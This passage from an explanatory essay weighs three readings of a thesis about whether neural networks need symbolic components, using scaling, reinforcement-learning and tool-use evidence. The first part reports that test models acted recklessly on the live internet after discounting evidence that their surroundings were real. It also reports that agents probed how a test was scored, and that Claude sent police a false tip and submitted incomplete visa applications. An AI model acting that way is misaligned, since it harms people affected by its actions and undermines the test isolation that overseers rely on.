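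Anthropic's cases involved both a false belief and reckless behaviour. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The false belief therefore came from people, but a good world model should have corrected it, because the models came across evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found that they discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt to hide it. A careful person who was unsure whether a system was real would have stopped to find out, so uncertainty about the facts can't fully explain the models' behaviour.

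The Hugging Face case looks more like misdirected aims. METR investigated and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. That requires a fairly good grasp of the situation, including that someone would be grading them. A more accurate world model might have made these agents more effective at the wrong task.

Less dramatic mistakes also happened outside security tests. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. Anthropic said it was cutting its internal tests off from the live internet.

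That response is an external control of the kind the whole-system reading recommends, and it works whether the fault lies in an agent's beliefs or its aims. Like other such controls, it depends on being set up correctly. Anthropic's security tests were already supposed to be isolated, but conventional software failed to contain the models because someone had misconfigured it.

### Scale, reinforcement learning and tools

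The record since 2019 bears differently on the three readings, because the improvements had different causes.

| Improvement | Main cause | Symbolic components added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About a hundred times more weights, and more text | None |
| GPT-3 to InstructGPT | Training on instructions and people's ratings | None |
| GPT-4 to o1, on planning | Reinforcement learning to reason at length | None |
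| Chatbots to coding agents | Tools, and reinforcement learning in using them | Interpreters, test suites, search, permission rules |

The built-in reading has done worst. It implies that networks without designed-in symbols should keep failing at tasks such as tracking objects, planning and applying new rules, but they no longer fail at most of the examples its supporters chose. Only its claim about dependability has not been decisively refuted, because no conventional language model, with or without tools, has yet shown a known, high success rate in open-ended conditions.

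The whole-system reading has a better record. Marcus said that developers would need to add symbolic tools, and the most useful agents of 2026 depend on them. But the planning results and the Olympiad proofs of 2025 came from models with their tools switched off, so tools were not necessary for those abilities. The gap that tools fill has also narrowed with each generation of models, though tools may still be necessary for trust. Reinforcement learning makes the record harder to judge, because the rewards often come from symbolic programs that run a model's code or check its answers. These programs help train a network that contains no symbols, and no reading of the thesis counts them as symbolic components.

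Scores and bets can't show whether the functional reading is right. A model that says the clothes are at the dry cleaner's might be updating an internal record of where they are, or it might have seen enough sentences about dry cleaning to produce the right answer without one. The functional reading would predict the successes of the past few years if networks were learning to bind variables, and experiments on smaller models show that they sometimes do. Nobody has run such experiments on most of the widely reported abilities.
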